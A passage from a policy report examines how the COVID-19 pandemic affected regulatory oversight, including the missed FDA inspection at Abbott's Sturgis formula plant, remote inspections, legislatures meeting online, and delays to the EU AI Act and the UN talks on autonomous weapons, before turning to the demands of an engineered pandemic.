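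This kind of loss can happen without staff shortages or closed borders. AI oversight relies heavily on information from developers, and a government could suspend their reporting duties with a single announcement. It could restore those duties just as quickly, which would be much easier than replacing experienced inspectors.

### Whether late inspections do harm

Nursing homes with longer gaps between inspections had higher rates of health violations, according to a study described in the Long Term Care Community Coalition's *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2025). This is what we would expect if inspections prevent harm. The gaps did not affect the number of nurses. The coalition campaigns for better oversight of nursing homes, but it did not carry out the study.

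*Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* examined the fire safety and emergency inspections of nursing homes in the path of Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in September 2022. Residents were less likely to need hospital treatment after the storm if their home's inspection had been on time. Whether the home had met the standards made no clear difference. *Modernizing federal oversight of nursing home emergency preparedness* suggests that the inspection itself may be useful, perhaps more so than the written rules.

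Both results are correlations. A state that inspects late may also have poorly funded hospitals or emergency services, which would harm residents whatever the inspectors did. States can also visit troubled homes more often than good ones, which would hide some of the harm from long gaps between inspections. Late inspections probably do some harm, but this evidence does not show how much.

### The infant formula plant in Sturgis

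The best-known missed inspection was at a factory in Sturgis, Michigan, where Abbott made powdered infant formula. In February 2022 Abbott recalled several products and stopped production after the FDA found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young infants, there. Abbott supplied about 40 percent of American infant formula and made about 40 percent of its supply at Sturgis, so the country lost roughly 16 percent of its formula production. The closure put more pressure on a supply chain that the pandemic had already strained, as the FDA later acknowledged, and parents faced a serious shortage.

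The FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2022) confirms that investigators visited the plant from 16 to 24 September 2019. They found that Abbott was not testing a representative sample of finished formula before distribution. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), the FDA had planned another visit for the week of 21 September 2020 but had suspended all routine inspections because of the pandemic. Investigators did not return until 20 September 2021.

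The FDA had the equivalent of five full-time employees inspecting infant formula plants in every year from 2019 to 2022, so a lack of staff did not cause the gap. The law required a visit every three years, and did not require one in 2020. Annual inspections were the FDA's own practice.

The missed visit did delay the FDA in learning about contaminated formula. Abbott found *Cronobacter* in finished formula twice between the inspections. It recorded the first case on 25 September 2019, the day after investigators left, and the second in June 2020. It rejected both batches before they reached shops, and the law did not require it to tell the FDA about undistributed contaminated formula. Investigators would almost certainly have seen both records in September 2020, but they did not see them until a year later.

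The investigators' response to this information in 2021 is the best guide to what they would have done in 2020. They found five faults, including unclean conditions and poor handwashing, but left Abbott to correct them voluntarily, and production continued. By the next inspection, Abbott had corrected four of the five and made progress on the last, yet investigators found that it still lacked adequate controls against contamination. A single visit in 2020 would therefore probably not have prevented the closure. There is also little reason to expect that the FDA would have responded more forcefully in 2020. The 2019 inspection had already found one batch that tested positive for *Cronobacter*, so by 2021 investigators knew of three, and they still left the corrections to Abbott. An earlier visit might have helped indirectly, by giving Abbott another year to correct its faults and the FDA an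 earlier chance to check the results.

The visit might also have missed problems if the plant had expected it and prepared. The FDA had planned to inspect 19 of 20 formula plants in the same two-week period every year from 2019 to 2022. A former supervisor at Sturgis told Politico that the plant prepared heavily before audits.

Several other failures delayed the FDA's response, and the pandemic contributed to only some of them:

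| Failure | Delay | Part played by the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| The September 2020 inspection did not take place | 12 months | Direct cause |
| FDA staff archived a whistleblower's first complaint, from February 2021, by mistake | Over 15 months | None evident; the post responsible for such complaints fell vacant in early January 2020 |
| Senior officials did not receive the second complaint, from October 2021 | Nearly 4 months | Partial; the FDA blamed mailroom staffing for lost paper copies, but staff who received it by email did not alert senior leaders |
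| Investigators began an urgent inspection late | 102 days | An outbreak at the plant accounts for the last 28 days |

On the day the 2021 inspection began, the FDA received a report of an infant who had fallen ill with *Cronobacter* after drinking formula from Sturgis. The staff who handled it did not know that their colleagues were at the plant, and the investigators left without hearing about the complaint. The inspector general mainly faulted the FDA for failing to pass on complaints and act on them, and for weak recall procedures, but did not blame the missed inspection for the crisis.

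It is also uncertain whether formula from Sturgis made anyone ill. The FDA counted four infants who were hospitalized with *Cronobacter* infections after consuming it, two of whom died. Genetic tests did not match the bacteria from the infants to those from the plant, though samples were not available for every case. The inspector general originally wrote that a faster response might have prevented these illnesses, but removed the statement after the FDA objected that nobody had shown that the plant caused them. However, an internal FDA evaluation from March 2022 had concluded that the cases shared a source.

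The missed inspection at Sturgis therefore delayed a warning by a year, and may have allowed bad conditions to last longer. There is no good evidence that it caused the deaths, and the argument that it caused the shortage is speculative. If the law had required manufacturers to report contaminated batches, the FDA would have learned of the problem sooner than through an annual inspection, even in a normal year.

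The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA write procedures for deciding which inspections are urgent enough to go ahead during a public health emergency, and for starting them promptly. The office says the recommendation remained open until April 2026, six years after the FDA first suspended routine inspections.

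## Arrangements that kept oversight working

Most of the FDA's investigators stayed at home in 2020, but the agency still had ways to check factories it could not visit. Many parliaments that could not gather in one room met online. Some work also had protections from before the pandemic, such as a legal deadline or money reserved for a single purpose.

### Checking a factory from a distance

The FDA could accept another regulator's inspection, demand a factory's records, test its products or watch a live video tour. According to GAO, only another regulator's inspection could fully replace a surveillance inspection, and only if the FDA had judged that regulator equivalent to itself.

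| Substitute | Could it replace a surveillance inspection? | Use by the FDA (financial years unless months are given) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections by recognised European regulators | Yes | More than 160 in 2020, up from about 100 in 2019 |
| Records requests | No, but sometimes an inspection before a drug's approval | Nearly 600 in 2021 |
| Sampling and testing | No | Led to 54 import alerts from March to December 2020 |
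| Live video | No | Nine from 2021 to 2023 |

The FDA had long accepted inspections that European regulators carried out in their own countries. During the pandemic it also began to accept some of their inspections elsewhere, such as in India and China. But European regulators had also cut travel, so few new reports arrived. The FDA used about 30 of these reports in the 2021 financial year and fewer than five in 2023. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, puts the total number of inspections under the recognition agreements at 44 in 2022, far below the 2020 figure. Partner regulators can cover for one another in a local emergency, but a pandemic limits travel for all of them at the same time.

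The arrangement was also weakest in India and China, where it was needed most. The two countries have nearly 40 percent of the foreign factories that supply the American market, and the FDA has no recognition agreement with either. Factories there often make drugs for Europe and the United States on separate lines or in separate buildings, so a European inspector may never see the part that supplies the United States.

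Before the pandemic, the FDA had replaced visits with records requests at only ten factories, in places with travel warnings. When it began sending hundreds of requests, companies often did not know what investigators wanted. Some sent the wrong documents or far too many, and some had to split them across several emails because the attachments were too large. Until mid-2021, companies often could not tell when a review had finished or whether investigators had found violations.

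Denigan-Macauley reported that between March and December 2020 the FDA placed 64 foreign factories on import alert, which allows officials to detain their products at the border. Sampling led to 54 of these alerts, records requests to nine and a foreign regulator's report to one. Sampling works well when officials know what to look for, such as methanol in hand sanitiser. But it cannot show whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, so it is much less useful for finding a careless factory whose products have not yet gone wrong.

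Live video had the most obvious practical problems. Staff in the United States had to work through the night to see factories in Asia, and thick walls and machinery blocked the Wi-Fi. The company being inspected also held the camera, so investigators saw only what it showed them.

The FDA also had no legal power to make companies take part in remote evaluations. It can take action if a factory stops an investigator from photographing a machine during a visit, but it could not if a factory refused to turn the camera during a remote evaluation. Records requests were compulsory, but a phone call to explain a document would have turned the request into a voluntary remote evaluation. Investigators were therefore reluctant to call and relied on email, which slowed the requests down.

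Remote work helped the FDA when borders were closed, but it did little to make up for investigators who were reassigned or missing. FDA officials told GAO that, travel aside, a remote assessment takes about as long as an inspection, and largely the same people do both. AI evaluators can do much of their testing remotely, but they would also need a legal right to the access they ask for. If they can test only the version of a model that its developer provides, the developer controls what they see, much as a company does when an investigator watches its video.

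The FDA kept all of these tools after 2022, mostly for narrower purposes. The number of inspections it used under the recognition agreements recovered to 190 in the 2023 financial year and 198 in 2024. It still requests records to decide whether a factory needs a visit, to investigate suspected faults and to review drug applications, but it does not plan to use them routinely in place of surveillance inspections unless travel becomes difficult again. The agency would at least start another pandemic with written procedures. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) describes the final guidance of June 2025 on remote assessments. *FDA finalizes guidance on alternative inspection tools* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports further guidance that September on replacing some visits before a drug's approval.

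### Parliaments that could meet online

The parliaments of Brazil and Nepal show how much being able to meet online could matter. *Legislative leadership in the time of COVID-19* (Gordon and Cheeseman, 2021) studied both because experts had rated them equally effective before the pandemic, at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Brazil's Congress had a skilled in-house digital team and moved online quickly. It overturned several of President Bolsonaro's vetoes, including one on compulsory masks. When the health ministry took down its data on cases and deaths, members demanded the figures, and a congressional committee approved a parallel count.

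Nepal's parliament adjourned when the national lockdown began in March 2020. Members asked for virtual sittings, but the secretariat said parliament had neither the rules nor the technology for them. Parliament met in May and June for the budget and a constitutional amendment, and members had little chance to question the government's response to COVID-19. Some committees continued to meet in person, though less often, and they could not compel ministers to attend.

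Technology only partly explains the closure of Nepal's parliament. Power struggles inside the ruling party also contributed, and the virus gave the government a good excuse. India's government resisted calls for virtual sittings, and parliament did not meet between late March and 14 September. *Should I Stay (Open) or Should I Close?*, a study of legislatures in 159 countries, found no relationship between the severity of COVID-19 and the limits on a legislature's work. Legislatures in democracies were fairly safe from closure. Technology reduced the risk in partly free countries, where governments had more opportunity to use the virus as a pretext.

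Gordon and Cheeseman tracked legislatures in 65 countries and found that 52 percent sat regularly from March to May 2020, 35 percent sat irregularly, and 12 percent sat rarely or not at all. "Regularly" meant at least four sittings a month in two of the three months, which is a low standard. About 77 percent of the legislatures had some ongoing oversight of the COVID-19 response between April and September.

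These figures probably overstate how much scrutiny took place, because they measure whether a legislature had the opportunity to check the government, not how well it used that opportunity. Hungary received full marks even though its parliament had let the government rule by decree. *Parliamentary oversight of governments' response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chiru, 2023) reviewed almost 150 publications on 31 democracies and also found that scrutiny varied widely. It held up best in established democracies and worst where parliament had already been weak. In half of the 26 countries with comparable data, emergency measures did not limit parliament's lawmaking role.

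Parliaments that stayed open still lost some of the work around their formal sittings. *Pandemic Parliaments* (Rayment and VandenBeukel, 2020) found that Canadian legislatures mostly preserved lawmaking and scrutiny in a shortened form, while their representation of citizens suffered most. The Conversation's *Pandemic parliaments* (2022), which draws on interviews about nearly 80 countries, describes a similar loss of public consultation. Gordon and Cheeseman add that legislatures heard from a narrower group of experts. That would be a serious loss for AI legislation, because few legislators know the subject well enough to question a developer without help.

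Rules that let legislators work remotely can also strengthen party leaders. Britain's House of Commons ended remote voting on 2 June 2020 and later relied on proxy votes. According to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary Monitor 2021*, party whips, whose job is to keep members in line, cast 95 percent of the proxies when proxy voting was most widely available.

Few of the new arrangements lasted. Chiru found that parliaments very rarely made new oversight tools permanent, though Denmark set up a permanent epidemics committee. Finland made remote committee meetings permanent in 2021. Britain returned to in-person sittings, although the Institute for Government had advised it to consider keeping some of the new methods.

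### What legislators discussed once they could meet

Legislators can keep meeting and still spend their time on the emergency. During the Easter recess of 2020, House of Commons committees took evidence remotely 12 times, always about the coronavirus. Fowler (2020), in *Remote select committee evidence-taking is a Coronavirus change that should be kept*, calculated that this was almost a quarter of all such recess hearings since 2000.

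This is weaker evidence of crowding out than it looks, because committees seldom hold hearings during a recess unless something is urgent. Once the House returned, they also took evidence on other subjects. *Pandemic-related select committee activity*, a teaching resource from the Politics Shed, quotes the Institute for Government's figures on committee inquiries. The Women and Equalities Committee had the highest proportion related to COVID-19, at six of 12, followed by the Health and Social Care Committee, at four of 11. These counts show that specialist committees continued to examine other subjects, though not how they divided their time, because inquiries vary in size.

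The Commons spent just over a fifth of its time on the pandemic in the 2019–21 session, so most of its time went to other business. But that other business was not affected equally, because COVID-19 restrictions at times limited debates started by backbenchers (members with no government or senior opposition post). Those debates are one of the few ways to raise a subject that party leaders have neglected. The government also gave members a single day to debate its trade deal with the European Union.

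Reduced sitting hours add to the effect. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, criticised the Commons for limiting its hybrid sittings, with some members in the chamber and others online, to three days a week. Suppose a chamber cuts its week from four days to three and then spends a fifth of the remaining time on the emergency. The time left for everything else is

3/4 × 4/5 = 0.60

or 60 percent of the normal amount.

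Denmark's record is a clearer sign of crowding out. According to Chiru, its parliament passed 62 bills between February and mid-June 2020, almost the same as the 63 in the corresponding session of 2019. But 25 of the 62 concerned COVID-19, which left 37 on other subjects, about 41 percent fewer than the 2019 total. The number of bills passed doesn't show this drop on its own. The comparison is rough because an election in June 2019 disrupted that year's session.

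Brazil's Congress, meeting online, effectively checked the president's handling of COVID-19, but much of its other oversight lapsed because of a choice about which committees should work. It created special committees on COVID-19, while its ordinary committees stopped functioning. Gordon and Cheeseman concluded that this left "a large void in the scrutiny of other areas". To keep working in a pandemic, an AI committee needs its own meeting time and staff as well as a video link.

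### Lists of essential work

An agency can also protect oversight by deciding which tasks must continue. The FDA's "mission critical" rule allowed officials to approve urgent inspections case by case, and a few went ahead while routine visits were suspended. The agency's staff in China resumed work in October 2020 and completed nine inspections for pending drug applications by mid-January. It helped that they did not have to cross a border.

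They carried out no surveillance inspections in that period. The infant formula plant at Sturgis also missed its 2020 inspection because the FDA counted it as routine. A list protects work that officials already know is urgent, but routine checks are meant to find problems that nobody has reported. An AI agency that continued only its investigations of known incidents would miss such problems too, so its list would need to include testing new models.

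### Deadlines that kept running

A deadline is most useful when something happens automatically if officials miss it. Chiru found that 13 of the 31 countries put expiry dates, known as sunset clauses, in their COVID-19 laws. An emergency power with such a date ends unless the government gets parliament to renew it.

The Czech state of emergency had a time limit, so the government needed parliament's approval to extend it. Parliament extended it three times in spring 2020, but from mid-May there was no majority for another extension. The government declared a new state of emergency in October, which parliament extended five times before refusing in February 2021. Other parliaments used renewals to bargain. Romania's parliament required a report on the government's measures every seven days, and Spain's prime minister agreed to appear before Congress every two months in return for a six-month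 extension.

The British government rushed the Coronavirus Act through Parliament in March 2020 and promised a review after one year. The review took place on schedule, but the scrutiny was poor. *Parliament's One‐Year Review of the Coronavirus Act 2020* (Lock, Grez Hidalgo and de Londras, 2021) found that the review had too little time, that the government's reports beforehand were late and inaccurate, and that the government framed the decision as all or nothing. The review also failed to address major human rights concerns.

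Officials can also suspend a deadline, as CMS did with the 15-month limit for nursing home inspections. The Czech, Romanian, Spanish and British deadlines all concerned emergency measures, so they drew legislators back to the pandemic rather than to other risks. A bill that must pass every year can do more for an unrelated subject, as when the main US AI law of the period passed as part of a defence bill. A review date in an AI law could force a decision during a pandemic, but a distracted legislature might renew the law without examining it.

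### Money reserved for one purpose

In December 2020, Congress reserved $3.5 million of the FDA's budget for trials of unannounced inspections abroad. The agency could not start at once because it was still announcing every inspection in advance. It began the trial in India and China in March 2022, and RAPS later reported that the FDA had completed about 62 percent of the planned visits. The reserved money did not prevent a delay of more than a year, but the project survived the pandemic, and in 2025 the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections to more foreign factories.

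Funding did not prevent the FDA from missing the 2020 inspection at Sturgis, since the agency still had its infant formula inspectors. A protected budget could keep an AI testing team employed through a pandemic, but the team would also need permission to continue its routine work and senior officials with time to act on its findings.

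## What happened to AI policy in 2020–2022

AI policy was new but already active when the pandemic began. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020, according to Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021). The European Commission was preparing a law on AI, and a UN group was discussing weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. Both were working to timetables set before the pandemic, and comparing those timetables with what happened is the most direct test available of whether a pandemic crowds out AI policy.

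### Europe's AI law came almost four months late

Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the European Commission in December 2019, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. Instead, the Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 19 February 2020 and invited comments on possible rules. The law was therefore behind the schedule she had promised before Europe had its first large outbreak.

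The White Paper suggested extra duties for the most hazardous uses of AI, possibly including tests and audits before a system could go on sale. The European Commission planned to propose the law in the last quarter of 2020. In May 2020 it postponed the proposal to the first quarter of 2021, and it published it on 21 April 2021, 111 days past its original target.

Some of the delay clearly came from the pandemic. The Commission extended the deadline for comments on the White Paper by 26 days, from 19 May to 31 May and then to 14 June (Agence Europe, *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14*, 2020). It had acknowledged that COVID-19 made it harder for some people to respond to consultations (Mondaq, *EU adjusted 2020 work programme*). Scotland's government directly named the pandemic as its reason for giving people eight more weeks to comment on its AI strategy (Scotland's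 AI Strategy, *Consultation extended to 22 May 2020*, 2020).

But the longer consultation can't explain the whole delay. The Commission had planned the Digital Services Act for the same quarter as the AI law, and both needed an impact assessment, a formal study of a law's likely effects. The consultation on the Digital Services Act stayed open until September 2020, almost three months after the one on AI closed, yet the Commission proposed that Act in December. Senior officials seem to have given it priority. It may also have been easier to write, since it updated existing rules for online services, while no country had a general AI law to copy.

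The AI proposal was then delayed for a reason that had no obvious link to COVID-19. In mid-December 2020 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the AI assessment a negative opinion. Officials revised the assessment substantially, the board approved it in late March 2021, and the Commission published the proposal a month later. If the board had approved the first version and the remaining steps had still taken a month, the proposal would have come out in mid-January. By that estimate, the revision caused about three months of the delay, and everything before it caused two or three weeks.

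The pandemic could still have caused more of the delay. Officials had been working to the later date since May, and might otherwise have sent their draft to the board in the autumn. The board might have rejected that draft too, but officials would have finished revising it sooner. Working from home may also have made their assessment weaker. A reasonable estimate is that the pandemic delayed the proposal by two weeks to three months.

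Even three months is short compared with the more than three years it took for the Commission's published proposal to become law in August 2024. The European Parliament and the member states spent much of 2023 arguing over rules for general-purpose AI models, which the original proposal had barely considered. Those models had become much more prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and an earlier proposal would have run into the same dispute.

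The pandemic also gave officials a new reason to take an interest in AI. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Irina Orssich, who led an AI team at the European Commission, said in spring 2020 that the first priority should be to explore how AI could help fight the virus. This made AI partly relevant to the crisis, but as a tool to promote rather than a risk to control. An official looking for ways to use AI in hospitals is working on AI policy but not on AI oversight.

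### What counting mentions can show

The largest recorded fall in attention to AI was at central banks. Prattle, a company that analyses their publications, counted 1,020 mentions of AI by 16 central banks in 2019 and 225 in 2020, a fall of 78 percent. The AI Index attributes this to COVID-19, because most of the banks' communications in 2020 dealt with the economic downturn.

Other counts mostly rose or held steady:

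| What researchers counted | Earlier figure | Figure in the pandemic years |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI by 16 central banks | 1,020 in 2019 | 225 in 2020 |
| Mentions of AI in US congressional documents | 149 in 2017–18 | 506 in 2019–20; 295 in 2021 alone |
| Laws mentioning AI in 25 countries | 1 in 2016 | 18 in 2021 |
| US federal laws mentioning AI | 3 a year in 2018 and 2019 | 3 a year in 2020 and 2021 |

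The figures for legislatures come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*. The congressional figure for 2019–20 includes more than a year before the pandemic, so it can't show by itself that attention held up. The previous edition separately counts congressional proceedings by calendar year. Mentions of AI and machine learning rose in 2020 in the US Congress and the British Parliament but fell in Canada's.

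The explanation for the central banks is plausible, since they were handling an economic emergency and a fall of more than three quarters in one year is hard to explain without some large event. Legislatures have many committees, so some members can discuss AI while others deal with the virus. A central bank gives far fewer speeches and publishes fewer reports, and in 2020 nearly all of its audiences wanted to hear about the economy.

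However, a count of mentions is weak evidence of how much supervision took place. Some of the banks' earlier mentions were about governance, such as the Dutch central bank's 2019 guidelines on how financial companies should use AI, but others were about using AI to forecast exchange rates. A bank's supervisors could also have kept checking how lenders used AI after its governor stopped mentioning it, or a governor could have given speeches about AI without assigning anyone to supervise it.

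The rise in congressional mentions of AI also calls for caution. The 2021 edition counted 486 mentions for 2019–20. Half came from the Congressional Research Service, whose staff write briefings for members. Another 173 were pieces of legislation, most of which never became law, and 70 were committee reports. This fits Simon's account of attention, in which specialists can keep working during an emergency.

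In 2021 members of Congress proposed 130 bills related to AI, and three became law. Congress had also passed three such laws in 2018 and three in 2019, when fewer members wanted to legislate on AI, so the pandemic may not explain the low success rate in 2021.

The fall in Canadian mentions of AI is weak evidence that the pandemic crowded out the subject. The count covers only debates in Canada's House of Commons, which held few regular sittings between mid-March and late September 2020. It had never exceeded a few dozen mentions a year, so a handful of missed debates could explain the fall. Showing that members had lost interest would require the number of mentions per sitting day. The British count covers both houses and their committees, so it had more chances to rise.

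The counting method also affects the totals. For the British and Canadian parliaments, a speech that mentioned "artificial intelligence" counted once, however often the phrase appeared, and a speech that said only "AI" did not count. For Congress, each event counted once, however many members raised the subject.

Counts of laws have a different weakness, because they include any law that contains the words "artificial intelligence". The British entry for 2020 is a spending act that, among many other things, let the exams regulator explore the use of AI in marking. A Russian law of April 2020 set up a five-year experiment in Moscow that made it easier to develop AI, partly by letting companies process anonymised personal data. Neither law restricted AI developers much. The rise to 18 laws in 2021 shows that legislators were still writing about AI, but it could have happened without any increase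 in oversight.

Outside government, the number of AI policy papers from a group of US-based organisations peaked at 273 in 2020 and fell to 210 in 2021. If the pandemic had immediately drawn think tanks away from AI, the number should have fallen in 2020. But papers take months to write, so some of those published in 2020 were probably started before March.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

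The UN talks on autonomous weapons lost meetings, which are easier to measure than lost attention. Since 2014, states have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017 and decides by consensus, so a single state can block any agreement. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons. Its next task was to agree on recommendations for a review conference in December 2021.

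The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), had ten days of meetings planned for 2020. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, describes what happened to the sessions in *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2020) and in a postponement notice, *Meeting of the GGE on LAWS* (2021). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists the sessions that took place in 2021.

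| Session | Result |
|---|---|
| 22–26 June 2020 | Cancelled |
| 21–25 September 2020 | Went ahead, partly online, without Russia |
| 2–6 November 2020 | Postponed |
| 28 June – 5 July 2021 | Postponed |
| 3–13 August 2021 | Went ahead |
| 24 September – 1 October 2021 | Went ahead |
| 2–8 December 2021 | Went ahead; ended without substantive recommendations |

So the group met for five of its ten planned days in 2020. States also spent much of that year arguing about how to meet. Bruun (2021), in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, reports that most states, including France and the United States, favoured meeting wholly or partly online. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected, citing time differences and unequal access to technology. Russia wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person. Some work continued in writing,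 and the chair received 23 commentaries and working papers.

In 2021 the group more than made up the lost time. It met for 20 days, the most in any year so far, according to Bruun (2022), in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. Over the two years it met for

5 + 20 = 25 days

compared with ten days planned for 2020 and ten allotted for 2022. If extra meeting days count as attention, this was a rebound, and a fast one. It is possible that the group would have met more often in 2021 anyway, with the review conference approaching.

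Despite the extra days, the December session ended with only a few agreed paragraphs and no recommendation on what the group should do next. The chair published the rest of the draft as a personal summary, which carries less weight than agreed text. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* (2021) sets out the options the group had considered, which ranged from a binding treaty to no new rules, and states that far apart needed more than another week to agree.

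The lost year arguably still mattered. All the formal meetings of 2021 fell between August and December, which left delegates little time to consult their governments between sessions. Support was growing for a compromise that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. With a full year of talks in 2020, its supporters might have won over more states before the review conference.

They would still have needed the agreement of Russia, which held that existing law was sufficient and opposed any new binding rules. Many delegations considered its opposition a significant obstacle to progress. India, Turkey and the United States also thought the draft political declaration went too far. Most of these disagreements were older than the pandemic. Bruun describes several of the main positions at the September 2020 meeting as similar to those of earlier years.

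Later talks are the best check on how much the pandemic contributed to the group's failure to agree. Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* describes the 2022 sessions, which began shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia asked for a postponement, partly because sanctions had stopped some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Two days into a five-day session, delegates were still discussing whether and how to hold it. In July, Russia took up much of the time with procedural questions, such as the role of civil society groups. The group again failed to agree on anything of substance.

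Another review conference, in November 2026, also ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, although no pandemic disrupted it. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the talks will continue until 2028.

Bruun suggests that some states, Russia in particular, may have exploited the pandemic to halt the talks. If so, the virus was an excuse, and Russia found others once that one was gone. The pandemic probably took several months of discussion from the talks, but it is unlikely to have prevented a treaty.

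### AI measures that went ahead

Several AI measures passed in these years, and each had some protection against a shortage of attention. Congress put the National AI Initiative Act, the main US law on AI of the period, in the defence bill that it has passed every year for about six decades. President Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. As a separate bill, the Act would have had to compete for time in the crowded last weeks of that Congress.

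The Act mainly coordinates and promotes AI research, but it also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write a framework for managing the risks of AI within two years. NIST published the framework in January 2023, within about a month of the deadline. The framework is voluntary and gave no agency the power to inspect or stop anything. NIST's timing suggests that an established agency with a clear task could keep to a schedule through the later part of the pandemic.

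The Global Partnership on AI, which brings governments and experts together to study the technology, began work in June 2020 with 15 founding members. By December it had 19, including the European Union, and had held its first summit. It could work online, and one of its early subjects was the use of AI against COVID-19. Like the Commission officials who looked for medical uses of AI, its members could present their work as part of the pandemic response. The partnership could publish only non-binding advice.

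In November 2019, the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI in time for their next general conference, two years later. An expert group sent governments a draft in September 2020 and gave them until the end of December to comment. The states adopted the recommendation on schedule in November 2021. It isn't legally binding, which made agreement much easier than in the talks on weapons, where several military powers feared losing an advantage.

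Governments also adopted some binding AI rules during the pandemic. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online, took effect in March 2022, while the country was enforcing some of the strictest COVID-19 controls in the world. They require companies to let users turn personalised recommendations off. China's internet regulator could issue them without waiting for a vote in a legislature. In the United States, Washington state passed a binding law on facial recognition, though it did so just as the emergency began.

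Even so, governments mostly adopted advice, strategies and support for research. The pandemic may have favoured such measures because they need less negotiation. But governments were already mainly publishing strategies and principles in 2018 and 2019, and there is little sign that they dropped nearly finished binding laws when the virus arrived.

### AI safety researchers who turned to COVID-19

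Some people who worked on the risks of AI did switch to working on the pandemic, and the best-known were a group around the University of Oxford. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, helped start an epidemic forecasting project in spring 2020. Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann and Mrinank Sharma, then doctoral students in machine learning at Oxford, led a study of how well government measures such as school closures had slowed infections in 41 countries. The journal *Science* published it in December 2020.

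The AI researchers who moved to pandemic work did so voluntarily. Governments suddenly needed their skills in statistics and modelling, and the researchers judged that the pandemic was a better use of their time. The biosecurity board was different because its members usually worked on infectious disease. AI researchers may therefore volunteer in a pandemic even if they seem unlikely to be reassigned.

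Members of the group published further studies in 2021 and 2022, on the second wave in Europe and on masks. Papers often appear many months after the research, so the group's most intense work on COVID-19 probably lasted about a year, with some work continuing into a second. The researchers then returned to AI. Kulveit set up a research group on AI alignment in Prague, Brauner and Mindermann helped write a widely read 2023 paper on managing extreme risks from AI, and Sharma worked on safety at the AI company Anthropic.

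These cases show that safety researchers can leave for a pandemic and come back, but not how many did. The field was small, so a few departures could matter. Suppose it had 300 full-time researchers and ten of them spent a year on COVID-19. The loss would be

10 / 300 ≈ 3 percent

of a year's work. The real figure could be higher or lower. The loss would also depend on who left, since one person who leads a team is harder to replace than several who have just joined one.

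In 2020 these researchers were doing academic work, and no government was waiting for their results before letting a company release a model. Their absence delayed some papers, but they also added to knowledge of how to control an epidemic, which may well have been worth more at the time.

### How much the pandemic crowded out

AI policy was probably delayed by a few weeks or months where it depended on consultations and meetings. It lost most of the attention it had been getting only at central banks, and the effect on their supervision of AI is unknown. There is no good example of a binding AI law that would have passed in these years without COVID-19. The numbers of bills and reports kept rising, but no one can tell from the totals whether they would have risen faster without the pandemic.

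Part of the reason is that AI was already a minor issue for most politicians, so the pandemic could not take much of their attention away from it. Specialists did most of the work on AI policy. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in the middle of 2020, and no government tested it before the company offered it to customers, but none would have done so in 2019 either. Britain set up the first state institute for testing advanced AI models in November 2023, after the international emergency had ended.

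Delay also carried less risk then. Few officials thought that AI models could do serious harm within the next year, and the models of 2020 could not reliably write a working program of any length. Postponing a law by three months left the public exposed to much the same systems as before. The good record of these years is therefore mildly reassuring about whether governments can keep writing strategies and draft laws during a pandemic. It provides almost no evidence about how agencies that test models on a deadline would cope, because those agencies did not exist.

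## How an engineered pandemic would make different demands

The bodies that now test AI models for governments have never operated during a pandemic, and COVID-19 may be a poor guide to what they would face in an engineered one. After an attack, officials would have to find the attackers before they released anything else, while hospitals were filling up. After an accident, officials would have to find out which laboratory the pathogen came from, perhaps without the laboratory's cooperation.

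### What an attack would add

In February 2025, 14 senior figures from government, industry and research worked through a fictional attack at the Munich Security Conference. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which the conference ran with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. In the scenario, an extremist group poses as a biotechnology startup and uses AI design tools to alter a virus that normally causes mild illness in children. The altered virus can cause paralysis and death, and cases appear in several cities at once.

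| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | Stage of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | Scientists see signs of genetic engineering |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | Authorities identify the group |
| 14 August 2027 | about 857 million | about 60 million | Vaccine distribution begins |

The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021. The fictional pandemic kills four times as many people in little more than half the time. At that severity, every office would lose staff to illness, caring duties and fear, whether or not the emergency needed their skills. AI evaluators can do much of their work from home, but remote work would not make up for those who were too ill to work.

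The organisers chose a scenario severe enough to make senior people take the danger seriously, so its death toll is not a forecast. A real engineered pathogen might spread poorly or be less deadly than its makers intended.

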